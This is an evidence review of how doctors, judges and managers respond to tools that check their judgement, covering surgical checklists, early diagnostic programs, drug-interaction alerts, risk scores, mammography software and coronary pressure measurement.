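The best-known early success for medical checklists came from intensive care, where doctors often place a catheter in a large vein near the heart, which can let bacteria into the blood. In *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006), 108 units, mostly in Michigan, promoted five precautions: washing hands, using full sterile coverings, cleaning the skin with chlorhexidine, avoiding the groin and removing catheters patients no longer needed. Staff used a checklist and, except in emergencies, stopped any colleague who was not following the precautions.

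In the 103 units that reported data, the mean infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use after 16 to 18 months, and the median fell from 2.7 to zero. *Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units* (Pronovost, Goeschel and Colantuoni, 2010) found that the lower rates lasted a further 18 months.

Doctors in these units apparently tolerated a check that could interrupt them mid-procedure. The researchers could not randomise the units because every team wanted the programme and wanted to choose when to start. This is fairly strong evidence that doctors do not always resist such checks, although teams that did not want one could have stayed out.

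Besides using the checklist, each unit appointed a doctor and a nurse to lead the programme, put the necessary supplies on one cart and received regular reports of its infections. The researchers also wrote to hospital chief executives asking them to stock chlorhexidine. At the launch, 19% of the hospitals included it in their catheter kits, and six weeks after the letter 84% had it in stock. Nobody tested the parts of the programme separately. Peter Pronovost, who led the work, told American Medical News (2007) that greater attention to infections, rather than the particular steps, might explain the result.

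### The eight-hospital study

Gawande's team tested the surgical checklist in eight cities, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients who had surgery before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 who had surgery afterwards. Deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and major complications from 11.0% to 7.0%.

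Complications fell at every hospital, but by very different amounts. At one hospital they fell from 21.4% to 5.5%, while proper use of antibiotics rose from 30% of patients to 96%, which probably explains much of the improvement. At another, 94% of patients were already getting all six of the safety measures the researchers tracked. That figure did not change, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The checklist may have helped there by getting staff to talk to each other, or something else may have caused the fall.

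The study had no comparison group, so it cannot rule out other causes. People often work more carefully when they know researchers are studying them. Haynes and colleagues found that an observer's presence in the room did not explain the fall in complications, but staff knew about the study whether or not anyone was watching. All eight hospitals had also volunteered, and their managers supported the project. Pronovost was sceptical for this reason, telling a reporter that "you had people who bought in" (Respectful Insolence, *Surgical checklists as a strategy to reduce morbidity and mortality*, 2009).

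### Ontario and later studies

From July 2010, Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist, which allowed a test among hospitals that had not volunteered. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months afterwards, across 101 hospitals and more than 200,000 operations. Deaths within 30 days or in hospital went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance. Complications hardly changed, going from 3.86% to 3.82%. Among children in Ontario, the complication rate was 4.08% before and 4.12% after.

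Other results have been better. In Norway, Arvid Haugen and colleagues introduced the checklist to five surgical specialties in random order, which makes it less likely that some other improvement explains the results. They reported in 2015 that complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths also fell, but not by enough to rule out chance. The trial covered only two hospitals.

Harvard Gazette's *Checklists are boring, but death is worse* reports a 22% reduction in surgical deaths in a South Carolina checklist trial. The figure compares 14 hospitals that completed a voluntary programme with the rest of the state, and hospitals willing to finish it may have been improving anyway. In Scotland, deaths after surgery fell from 0.76% in 2000 to 0.46% in 2014. They fell fastest while hospitals were introducing the checklist, and patients who did not have surgery showed no similar improvement. But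 the checklist was part of a national safety programme that also changed other things.

### Poor use or weak effect

Ontario's disappointing result could mean that the checklist does little, or that teams did not really use it. Hospitals self-reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, wrote an editorial in reply to the study, and The Hospitalist reported his doubts under the headline *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. At a Dutch hospital that had made the checklist compulsory, teams completed it fully in only 39% of operations.

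Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. In the eight-hospital study, deaths fell by about 47% and complications by 36%. Suppose the checklist has these effects whenever a team completes it and no effect otherwise, and that teams in Ontario completed it as rarely as the Dutch did. The expected falls in Ontario are then

deaths: 0.39 × 47% = 18%

complications: 0.39 × 36% = 14%

The margin of error for deaths in Ontario runs from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, which just includes an 18% fall. We therefore can't tell from the death figures alone whether the checklist is highly effective but was seldom completed, or has no effect. The complication figures are more informative. Their margin of error allows a fall of no more than about 10%, so either the checklist was less effective than the eight-hospital study suggested, or Ontario teams completed it even less often than Dutch teams did. However,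 the complication figures came from administrative records, which are less reliable than patients' charts.

Comparing completed checklists with incomplete ones does not solve the problem. At the Dutch hospital, the odds of death after a fully completed checklist were 77% lower than before the hospital introduced it, and 57% higher after an uncompleted one. A list of reminders can hardly make that much difference. More likely, teams skipped the checklist when a patient was bleeding badly and needed surgery at once, and such patients die more often anyway. Urbach and colleagues also thought this kind of selection explained much of the difference.

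This uncertainty makes some resistance more reasonable. A surgeon who doubted the checklist in 2009 was discounting a dramatic result from a weakly designed study. By the spring of 2014, that surgeon could cite a much larger study that found no clear benefit.

### What staff wanted as patients

Staff at seven of the eight original hospitals were surveyed about the checklist, and 257 replied. Of these, 80% found it easy to use and 79% thought it helped prevent errors, while 20% felt it took a long time. If they were having an operation themselves, 93% would want the checklist used, and only four people said they would not.

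Although only 79% agreed that the checklist prevented errors, 93% wanted it for themselves as patients. At least two thirds of the 21% who did not agree, a group that included people who were neutral, must therefore have wanted it. These people were evidently not convinced that the checklist was useless.

The time the checklist takes may explain the staff's objections more simply than a dislike of being checked. Staff spend that time at every operation, whereas a patient gets any benefit without doing the work. A person can reasonably want a precaution for their own surgery, even if it probably won't help, and still find it tedious at the fourth operation of the day. A surgeon might also believe that other surgeons need the checklist, but the survey did not include a question on whether respondents thought their own work needed checking less than their colleagues' did.

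The survey also combined surgeons' answers with those of nurses, anaesthetists and technicians, and nobody knows how many people declined to answer. According to the Harvard Gazette, Gawande later told an audience that 25% of surgeons in a recent survey had called the checklist too long and unnecessary, and that 95% of those surgeons would want every item performed if they were the patient.

The pattern was similar ten years later. Urban, Burian and colleagues surveyed 2,032 people in five rich countries in 2019 for *Surgical Teams' Attitudes About Surgical Safety and the Surgical Safety Checklist* (2021), and 94% would want the checklist used for themselves or a close relative. Only about half said that everyone on their team fully stopped to take part. Nurses were more positive than doctors, particularly about efficiency, which 63% of nurses but 27% of surgeons and anaesthetists thought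 the checklist improved. However, the response rate was only about 1%, and just 160 respondents were surgeons.

### Who objected, and why

The National Health Service made the checklist compulsory in England, where *A qualitative evaluation of the barriers and facilitators toward implementation* (Russ, Sevdalis and Moorthy, 2015) found that resistance from senior clinicians was the most common obstacle. The trade publication Fierce Healthcare reports that half of the operating-room staff interviewed at ten English hospitals said colleagues resisted the checklist or failed to complete it. It also reports that 34% called the checklist inappropriate or illogical and 29% thought it a waste of time.

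Hierarchy seems to have mattered less in France. *Barriers to staff adoption of a surgical safety checklist* covers 18 cancer centres, where researchers examined 1,440 operations, interviewed staff and watched some teams at work. The most common problem, found in 16 centres, was that the checklist repeated items on checklists staff already used. Surgeons and anaesthetists communicated badly in ten centres, and staff in nine centres saw no benefit for the time they spent. The researchers named traditional hierarchy as a barrier in only six.

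Duplication alone can explain why a surgeon objects to confirming something that a colleague confirmed ten minutes earlier, without any appeal to professional autonomy. But it is more comfortable to complain to a researcher about duplication than to admit disliking instructions from a nurse, so interviews and questionnaires may understate the importance of hierarchy.

Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues interviewed 29 nurses, 13 surgeons and nine anaesthetists in Canada in 2011 for *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (2014). Most thought the checklist had benefits, such as better preparation and correctly labelled specimens. But many said management had imposed it, often by memo or email, with little training and no time to try it out. One anaesthetist said, "It's been forced on us." Others questioned the evidence for it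 or worried about delays.

Nurses also complained about the checklist. They often had to lead it as well as document it, which meant more work, and some lacked the confidence to direct a surgeon who did not want to take part. This suggests that the checklist did not simply shift power from surgeons to nurses, since a nurse may have the formal authority to stop a surgeon but find it too unpleasant to use.

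Pereira, da Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *Safe surgery checklist*, pooled results from a review of 43 studies. They estimated that 44% of professionals reported resistance to the checklist or disbelief in its benefits, 22% considered it a waste of time and 14% found it redundant. The studies varied so much that these averages are a poor guide to any one hospital. The 44% also combines resistance with disbelief, which can have different causes. A surgeon who doubts the benefit after reading the Ontario study is responding to evidence, but one who believes in the benefit and still refuses must have another reason.

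### Refusing and ticking boxes

Some surgeons openly refused to use the checklist. A surgeon in British Columbia told Gagliardi and colleagues that surgeons at first "were refusing to do it". More often, somebody read the items while other team members were absent, talking or rolling their eyes. Staff then often recorded the checklist as complete.

Often one person ignored the checklist and another ticked the box. An Ontario surgeon explained that nurses tended to mark it complete because a manager would otherwise ask why the operation had gone ahead. A hospital's 99% compliance rate may therefore show mainly that its nurses filled in the form.

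Figures from observation are lower than those from the forms. According to Fierce Healthcare, English teams used the checklist in 97% of cases but completed it in only 62%. The French centres used it in 90% of operations, and their checklists were on average 61% complete. Even the English completion rate is far higher than the 8.8% of general operations in which Michigan surgeons used newly acquired robots. But the checklist was mandatory in English hospitals and the robot was optional in Michigan, so this comparison cannot show that surgeons preferred the checklist.

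These figures fit the prediction that when an employer or regulator insists, experts will comply in name only. Hospital records do not show this resistance, so a later study of patients may conclude that checklists do not work, even though teams barely used them.

### Changing the team as well as the list

In *Reality check for checklists* (2009), Bosk, Dixon-Woods and two colleagues, including Pronovost, objected to the popular account of Michigan as a triumph for a simple tool. They describe the programme as a complex cultural and organisational change. It secured resources from hospital administrators, changed who had power over whom, gave units reputational reasons to cooperate and gave them feedback on their performance. A hospital chief's blog post, *Checklists ain't all* (Running Hospital, 2010), quotes their view that the emphasis on checklists is "a distraction from the plot". They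 argue that safer care requires hospitals to simplify what staff have to do, measure results and improve the culture.

In Penn Today's *Hospital Checklists Need a Reality Check, According to Penn Collaborative Study*, Pronovost says that checklists help people remember steps and make the minimum standard clear, but that hospitals have to use them wisely.

If this account is right, surgeons who resisted the checklist may have objected more to a change in authority than to the reminders. That would make the surgical checklist a poor test of whether experts dislike judgement-checking tools themselves, because hospitals also changed how the team worked when they introduced the checklist.

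Some evidence links the benefits of checklists to better teamwork. In the original study, complications fell most at the hospitals where staff attitudes to teamwork and safety improved most. But only seven hospitals supplied data, average attitudes improved by just 0.1 on a five-point scale, and staff may have become more positive because they saw patients doing better. A larger study looked at American veterans' hospitals, which trained surgical teams to hold briefings guided by checklists. Julia Neily and colleagues reported in 2010 that deaths fell by 18% at the 74 hospitals that had received the training and by 7% at the 34 that had not.

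This account can be used to excuse any failure, since someone can always say that a hospital neglected its culture. Ontario's experience is a partial test of it. Of the province's 101 hospitals, 97 had used a special intervention or educational programme to introduce the checklist, and hospitals that adopted it early, which may have been more enthusiastic, did no better than those that adopted it late. But the province had not required formal team training, and an educational programme might have been a single meeting. Randomly assigning hospitals to receive the checklist with or without thorough team training would be a stronger test.

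Adapting the checklist locally can make staff feel that it belongs to them and remove the duplication that annoyed French teams, but it can also remove the part that helps. Gagliardi and colleagues found that hospitals often rearranged the checklist to suit their routines, so that staff completed sections without the whole team present. Some small hospitals dropped the introductions. These changes made the checklist easier to accept, partly because they spared surgeons the conversation it was meant to produce. In Ontario, results did not differ much between hospitals that used a standard version and those that wrote their own.

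Support from senior doctors probably matters more than the checklist's wording. *Refining successful implementation strategies for the surgical safety checklist in high-income contexts* combines the 2019 survey with 51 interviews in the same five countries. It recommends recruiting influential champions from surgery, anaesthesia and nursing, explaining why the checklist exists, and sharing leadership of it. At some New Zealand hospitals, the anaesthetist led the first pause, the surgeon the second and a nurse the third, and staff said this made people take more interest. Gagliardi and colleagues cite a hospital where completion rose from 54% when surgeons led the whole checklist to 97% when each profession led its own part, and was still at that level 18 months later.

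Those interviews also suggest that a near miss in their own hospital, such as an operation almost performed on the wrong knee, persuades reluctant surgeons more than published complication rates do. An Australian anaesthetist described a unit where senior surgeons had ignored the checklist until one of them was involved in what was effectively surgery on the wrong site, after which the unit adopted it almost overnight. Private hospitals in Australia and Canada found it harder to insist on the checklist, because surgeons who disliked a hospital's rules could take their patients elsewhere.

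## Records of professionals overriding computer advice

Hospital forms hid much of the resistance to the surgical checklist. Advisory software usually leaves a better record because it can store both the advice and the decision that followed. These records show that experts ignored a great deal of advice, but whether they were wrong to do so varies by tool.

### Early diagnostic computers

In Leeds around 1970, the surgeon Tim de Dombal and colleagues built a program to diagnose sudden abdominal pain, which can mean appendicitis or nothing that needs an operation. A doctor recorded the patient's symptoms and examination on a form. The program then used Bayes' rule to estimate the probability of each of seven diagnoses. For each disease it calculated

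how common the disease is × how often it causes the first finding × how often it causes the second finding × …

and scaled the seven results to add up to 100%. In a test on 304 patients in 1971, the program's first choice was right in 91.8% of cases, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor who saw each patient. The doctors did not see the program's answers, so the test showed only that it was accurate, not that anyone would take its advice.

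*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) describes eight British hospitals' use of a diagnostic program. The first doctor's diagnosis was right for 45.6% of patients before the hospitals introduced the program and 65.3% afterwards. The share of inflamed appendixes that had burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Where the researchers encouraged doctors to use the computer, it assessed about three quarters of patients, though research assistants often did the typing. Of the 76 users who answered a survey, 23 said the program took too long when they were busy, and only four objected to it on principle.

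More than half of the gain came from the structured form, which reminded inexperienced doctors what to ask, much as a checklist would. Doctors who used only the form improved from 45.7% to 56.7%, and those who also had the computer reached 64.8%.

Few hospitals kept using the program without the support of a research project. Clyma and Lancaster (1993), in *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain*, investigated a trial in seven health districts in north-west England, only two of which were still using the system after a year. They blamed a lack of support from consultants, the negative attitude of junior doctors and too little clerical help. The first two reasons sound like resistance, but the junior doctors also had a practical complaint. According to Hasman, in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, the desktop version took five minutes per patient. A doctor who sees 15 to 20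 patients a day would spend 75 to 100 minutes using it.

The program was also less accurate away from Leeds. *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (Sutton, 1989) compared it with doctors on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The doctors were right 65% of the time, and the program between 48% and 59%. A possible reason is that every number in the calculation above could be wrong at another hospital. Hospitals that receive different kinds of patients have different rates of each disease, and Hasman notes that doctors in different places also understood the same medical terms differently. Sutton's review of the same year, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1989), reported that hospitals now made little use of the program, and advised them to concentrate on structured forms and on telling doctors how their diagnoses had turned out.

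An accurate program helps only doctors who consult it, and doctors who feel sure of a diagnosis see no reason to. Hasman describes junior doctors in a Dutch emergency department who had software that gave advice on treating fractures. They were more than 90% confident in their diagnoses, but fewer than 60% of those diagnoses were correct.

MYCIN, developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised doctors on which antibiotics to give for meningitis and blood infections. It applied about 450 rules of the form "if these findings are present, then this organism is likely". In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) gave ten difficult meningitis cases to MYCIN, five Stanford specialists and several other prescribers. Eight outside experts then rated the prescriptions without knowing that one set came from a computer. They found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable,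 compared with an average of 55.5% for the specialists. Ten cases is a small sample, but MYCIN was at least competitive with the specialists a doctor would otherwise have consulted.

Doctors never had the chance to reject MYCIN on the wards, because its developers decided not to test it there. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the developers' book about the project, gives mostly practical reasons. Doctors had to type answers to 50 or 60 questions per case, even though another computer in the same building already held some of those answers. MYCIN ran only on expensive research machines and covered only a few infections. Doctors preferred to phone a specialist. The developers also mention professional pride and legal liability, and they thought doctors disliked having to ask a machine for help.

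Their next program, ONCOCIN, advised on cancer treatment. In one experimental version, the doctor entered a plan and the program interrupted only if it rated the plan significantly worse than its own. The developers tried this form of second-guessing because they expected doctors to find it less of a burden than a long consultation. If they were right, doctors minded the work of consulting a computer more than they minded its disagreement.

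Doctors may also have worried about how consulting a computer looked to patients. Schaeffer (2013), in *CDS Tools and Patient Satisfaction*, reports experiments in which people read about a doctor making a diagnosis. They rated the doctor as less able and less professional for using a computer aid, but mostly not for asking a colleague. In a similar study, real patients gave lower ratings only for diagnostic skill.

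### The heart-attack score that doctors stopped using

Practical obstacles explain less in the case of a score for patients with chest pain. In the 1980s, American hospitals admitted about 1.5 million people a year to coronary care units, and half of them turned out not to have the heart trouble doctors suspected. Researchers in New England developed an equation that used four facts about the patient's history and three from a heart tracing to calculate the probability that the heart was short of blood. In their trial, it reduced unnecessary admissions by 30%.

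Corey and Merenstein (1987), in *Applying the Acute Ischemic Heart Disease Predictive Instrument*, tried the score at a community hospital in Pittsburgh, using a worksheet that took 30 to 60 seconds. Staff enrolled 58 of 462 eligible patients. The researchers then removed the consent forms and randomisation, which they thought had been a nuisance, and left the worksheets in a dispenser. Doctors used the score for two of the next 71 patients.

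The researchers interviewed the six doctors who had used the score most. Only one said the time it took was a problem. All six said they learned nothing new from the score, and none wanted to keep using it. Some had noticed that a patient with an obvious heart attack on the tracing could get the same score as one with an old electrical fault in the heart, and they trusted it less afterwards. Corey and Merenstein calculated that even the improvement in the original trial meant a different decision for only one patient in 16. A busy doctor could easily miss such a benefit, which fits the idea that experts trust improvements they can see.

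In a commentary printed with Corey and Merenstein's article, the physician Stephen Gehlbach asked why doctors eagerly adopted new scans and laboratory tests with little proof of benefit but resisted proven decision aids. He thought scans "do not compete with our mental processes", while a better equation made doctors wonder what their years of training had been for. His explanation is close to the hypothesis about second-guessing, although scans supply facts rather than extend a doctor's hands.

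Gehlbach suggested that doctors resist decision aids because most of these tools advise them to do less, and doctors fear missing a disease much more than treating a healthy person. In a study he cited, almost 80% of skull X-ray requests were for patients with none of the recognised reasons for one. The junior doctors responsible said they disagreed with the criteria, felt pressure from patients or colleagues, or considered the X-ray routine. If this, rather than pride, explains the resistance, doctors should accept tools that recommend more tests, even though those tools also second-guess them.

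Some doctors who stopped using the score, or never started, may still have learned from it. *What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?* (1997) describes a trial of the score at a small rural hospital. The trial failed because admissions to coronary care had already fallen sharply at least six months before it began, after doctors heard about the score at a departmental meeting. By then the junior doctors were sorting patients as well as the score could at its best, whether or not they looked at it. The hospital had no comparison group, so something else may have caused the change. But the study shows that counting how often doctors consult a tool can miss its influence on them.

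### Drug-safety warnings

Prescribing software produces far more advice than the early diagnostic programs did, because it checks every new prescription against the patient's allergies, kidney function and other medicines. *Impact of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Coupled With Clinical Decision Support* explains that designers generally accept many false alarms so that the software misses as few dangers as possible.

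When few prescriptions are harmful, most of the software's warnings can be false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 prescriptions would be harmful, and the software catches nine of them but wrongly flags 10% of the other 990, then 99 of its 108 warnings are false.

true warnings: 9

false warnings: 0.10 × 990 = 99

share of warnings that deserve dismissal: 99 ÷ 108 = 92%

This software flags 90% of harmful prescriptions and passes 90% of harmless ones. A doctor who read every warning and never made a mistake would still override the 92% that were false alarms. A doctor who dismissed every warning unread would override 100%, be right 92% of the time, and let through all nine harmful prescriptions that the software had caught. So neither a high override rate nor a high share of justified overrides shows whether doctors are paying attention. To make half of the warnings genuine, the designers would have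 to cut the false-alarm rate from 10% to about 0.9%.

Real override rates are often high. Doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug interaction warnings in 2020, according to Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*. This is almost exactly the rate of the faultless doctor in the example. The doctors' stated reasons also suggest that many of them weren't defying the advice. In 33% of overrides they said they would monitor the patient as recommended, and in another 27.1% they said they would adjust the dose as recommended. Some may have picked whichever reason closed the window fastest, but the rest were following the advice even though the software recorded an override.

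Other researchers asked reviewers to judge whether the overrides were clinically reasonable. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers drug-interaction warnings in primary care, where doctors accepted 40% of them. The National Academy of Medicine's *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* summarises a study of more than two million prescriptions. EHRIntelligence reports on kidney-function warnings at a Boston hospital, all of which doctors overrode.

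| Setting | Warnings that doctors overrode | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital inpatients, several kinds of warning | 73% | about 60% |
| Primary care, drug interactions | 60% | 68% |
| Outpatients, several kinds of warning | about half | 53% |
| Boston inpatients, advice to change a dose because of kidney function | 100% | 90.5% |

Approval rates varied widely between kinds of warning. Among the outpatients, reviewers approved 92% of overrides of allergy warnings but only 12% of overrides of advice about kidney function. The primary-care reviewers looked only at overrides by the 62 doctors who overrode most, so 68% may be too low for doctors in general.

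In most of these settings, doctors were right more often than not when they dismissed a warning, but they did not reliably pick out the few warnings that mattered. If the cases that the Boston reviewers examined were typical, about 3,500 of the 37,100 dismissals of dose advice were wrong. In another study, of intensive-care patients, about four overrides in five were appropriate, but the inappropriate ones were six times as likely to be linked to an injury from the drug.

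Doctors overrode warnings much less often when the warnings were narrowly targeted, whereas a general dislike of being second-guessed should lead to many overrides whatever the quality of the warnings. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* shows that doctors overrode between 34% and 40% of warnings about painkillers based on patients' genes in every year from 2020 to 2024, with no sign that they were tiring of them. Emergency doctors overrode only 4%, compared with 52% for family doctors and general physicians. This gap probably partly reflects how many of their patients had already taken such drugs, so it doesn't measure attitude alone.

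Overrides are regular enough for software to predict. *Impact of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Coupled With Clinical Decision Support* cites a system that predicted with 91–96% accuracy which warnings doctors would dismiss. A hospital could use it to silence useless warnings, but it would also silence any important ones that doctors habitually ignore.

### Judges and managers

Reviewers who judge a doctor's override are giving a second opinion, which may also be wrong. In courts and in hiring, researchers can often check what happened afterwards, such as whether a person committed another crime or stayed in the job, but only for some people. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out how they would have behaved outside.

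In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied how risk scores affected sentencing in Virginia. In the early 2000s the state began giving judges a score for people convicted of certain nonviolent crimes, and recommended alternatives to prison for those with low scores. Judges responded by lengthening sentences for high scorers and shortening them for low scorers. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

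Judges departed from the scores most consistently for young defendants. Youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so it raised a defendant's risk score, but judges have traditionally treated it as a reason for mercy. Such an override may be a poor prediction without being a mistake, because the judge is also considering how much blame a 19-year-old deserves. The study's main weakness is that it compares periods, and other things about Virginia's courts may have changed between them. It also cannot establish how much reoffending a judge should accept in exchange for leniency.

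In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang examined more directly whether overrides helped. They studied bail judges in one large American city, who saw an algorithm's recommendation before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial. If a judge releases 70% of defendants, the natural comparison is with an algorithm that releases the 70% with the lowest risk scores. But the judge overrode the recommendation and jailed some of those people, so the researchers could not observe how they would have behaved if released. Because cases reached judges more or less at random, more lenient judges had released similar defendants, and the researchers used those defendants' behaviour to estimate what the jailed ones would have done.

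By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those judges' overrides were no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seemed to use relevant information the algorithm lacked and to react less to dramatic recent events. Grove and Meehl had suspected that genuine "broken legs" existed but were rare, and the bail results suggest that a minority of experts can recognise them.

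No judge releases everyone, so the researchers had to infer how the riskiest defendants would behave, and the estimate depends on that inference. The measure of success also counts only missed court dates and new arrests, while a judge might reasonably care about other things, such as whether a defendant has children at home.

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that hired people for low-skilled service jobs. Applicants took an online test that rated them green, yellow or red, and managers could overrule the rating. After companies introduced the test, new employees stayed about 15% longer. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available. Managers who made more exceptions had employees who left sooner, the opposite of what the researchers would have expected if those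 managers had noticed something the test missed.

Managers who make many exceptions may differ in other ways. For example, they may run unpleasant workplaces that green applicants avoid. So the researchers also looked at green applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired later. These people stayed longer than the yellow applicants chosen ahead of them. Length of stay doesn't measure how well someone does the job, but where the companies recorded output, the researchers found no sign that workers hired as exceptions were more productive.

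The managers' behaviour fits overconfidence at least as well as resentment. A manager who likes an applicant in an interview may overrule the test without resenting it. None of the three studies measured how the judges or managers felt about the tool. Neither group has much use for a tool that extends the hands.

### Mammography software

Radiologists in the United States widely adopted a tool that checked their judgement. Computer-aided detection software, a forerunner of today's AI systems for reading mammograms, marked suspicious spots on a breast X-ray. The radiologist was supposed to read the X-ray first, then display the software's marks and look again at those places. The FDA approved the first such product in 1998, and Congress soon required Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, to pay extra for its use. By 2008, clinics were using it on about three quarters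 of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

In 2007 Joshua Fenton and colleagues published a study of 43 American centres, seven of which had introduced the software. At those seven, the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about 20%, with no clear increase in the number of cancers found. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues published a larger study, covering more than 300,000 women. Radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, and those who worked both with and without it missed more cancers when they used it. Neither study assigned the software at random, but together they give little reason to think it helped.

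False alarms were part of the problem, as with drug warnings. Only about five women in 1,000 have a cancer at a given screening, so nearly all the marks were on healthy tissue. British researchers found that the software improved some of radiologists' individual decisions and made others worse, and that the two effects roughly cancelled out. Some of the harm seemed to come from radiologists using the marks in ways the developers had not intended, such as taking an unmarked X-ray as reassurance.

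British clinics had no comparable fee, and they already had two people read each mammogram. ecancer's *Mammograms read by computers will boost cancer detection and reduce doctor workload* reports a British trial of 28,000 women in which one reader with the software did as well as two readers. The University of Aberdeen's *Mammograms read by computers will boost cancer detection and reduce doctors' workload* quotes a Cancer Research UK official as saying that the human reading would take precedence in any disagreement. Britain nevertheless kept its two human readers. The software would have replaced half of the reading there, so tired radiologists had more to gain from it than American ones did. The fee therefore looks like a more important influence on uptake than workload.

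The American experience is strong evidence that experts will let their workplaces use tools that check their judgement. It is weaker evidence that they welcomed the advice, because a radiologist could dismiss the computer's mark in a second, and the clinic collected the fee whether or not the radiologist followed it.

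## Comparisons of two tools within one profession

American radiologists accepted mammography software that checked their judgement, but nobody recorded how the same radiologists received a comparable tool that didn't check it. The best-documented comparison of two tools within one profession comes from cardiology. There is less evidence on physicians' attitudes to two kinds of software and on surgeons whose operating rooms have both robots and recorders.

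### Pressure wires and stents

Interventional cardiologists open narrowed heart arteries by threading a thin tube through a blood vessel and, usually, placing a small mesh cylinder called a stent. They first inject dye and film the arteries with X-rays. The resulting angiogram shows how narrow an artery is but not how much blood gets through, so *Coronary Angiography With Pressure Wire and Fractional Flow Reserve* (2019) advises against relying on appearance alone when deciding whether to place a stent.

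Fractional flow reserve (FFR) is a more direct test. The cardiologist passes a wire with a pressure sensor through the narrowing, gives a drug that raises blood flow to its maximum, and compares two pressures:

FFR = pressure beyond the narrowing ÷ pressure before it

If the pressure is 96 before the narrowing and 72 beyond it, the FFR is 0.75. A result of 0.80 or below counts as positive, meaning the narrowing restricts flow enough for a stent to be worth considering. This cut-off makes FFR more of a check on judgement than a blood-pressure cuff is, because the result can directly contradict what a cardiologist has already concluded from the angiogram. Unlike a drug warning, though, an FFR result appears only when the cardiologist asks for it.

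An international survey published in 2014 removed most of the practical reasons for not requesting further tests by letting participants ignore money and time. The 495 participants looked online at angiograms from five patients, all with narrowings of intermediate severity. The researchers knew the fractional flow reserve (FFR) of each narrowing but hid it. Participants could call a narrowing significant or not, or request a further test. They made 71% of their 4,421 decisions on appearance alone, and 47% of those decisions disagreed with the hidden measurement. They requested FFR in 21% of cases.

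Random guesses would have differed from the measurement about half the time. The researchers deliberately chose narrowings that are hard to judge by eye, so the result does not show how accurate cardiologists are in general. But these were also the cases in which guidelines recommended measuring.

In 2019 the researchers repeated the survey with the same five patients. Toth, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Revascularization decisions in patients with chronic coronary syndromes*, report that 334 participants made 59% of decisions by eye, and that 39% of those decisions disagreed with the measurement. They give the share decided by eye in the earlier survey as 66%, not 71%, so the improvement may have been fairly small. Participants did not request FFR more often than before. The growth in testing came from a newer pressure ratio, requested in 8% of cases, that doesn't need the drug.

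One narrowing shows how misleading an angiogram can be. A computer measured it as blocking 62% of the artery's width, but the median participant estimated 90%, and nine in ten called it significant without further testing. Its FFR was 0.83, on the harmless side of the cut-off. The 334 participants also disagreed with each other, producing 286 different plans for the same five patients.

The survey's organisers advertised it to as many as 60,000 people, so perhaps only about 0.6% took part. Respondents were probably more interested in such questions than most cardiologists. They also answered anonymously about patients they would never treat, so nobody could hold a contrary measurement against them. Fear of leaving a record is therefore an unlikely reason for not asking for one.

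### Why cardiologists didn't measure

Tebaldi, Biscaglia and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Routine Standards in Invasive Hemodynamic Assessment of Coronary Stenosis*, asked cardiologists treating real patients why they did not measure pressure. For 60 days each, 76 Italian hospitals recorded the cases in which a cardiologist measured pressure and those in which the study's criteria called for a measurement but the cardiologist decided against it. The most common reason given for the 681 skipped measurements (39.3% of answers) was that the angiogram and the patient's history were enough. Lack of time accounted for 4.1%, the drug's cost or side effects for 2.6%, and other costs for 2.5%.

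Most of the cardiologists who gave the leading reason said they were certain, either that the narrowing was significant (223 answers) or that it was not (164). Few rejected the tool itself, with only 68 answers that measuring would not improve their ability to judge narrowings. Most thought they did not need it for this patient, much like the Dutch junior doctors who were sure of their fracture diagnoses.

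A cardiologist might also find it easier to claim confidence by ticking "the data are sufficient" than to admit to worrying about losing the fee for a stent, and the participants knew that someone was auditing their practice. Money cannot be the whole explanation, however, since they left about half of the unmeasured narrowings without a stent.

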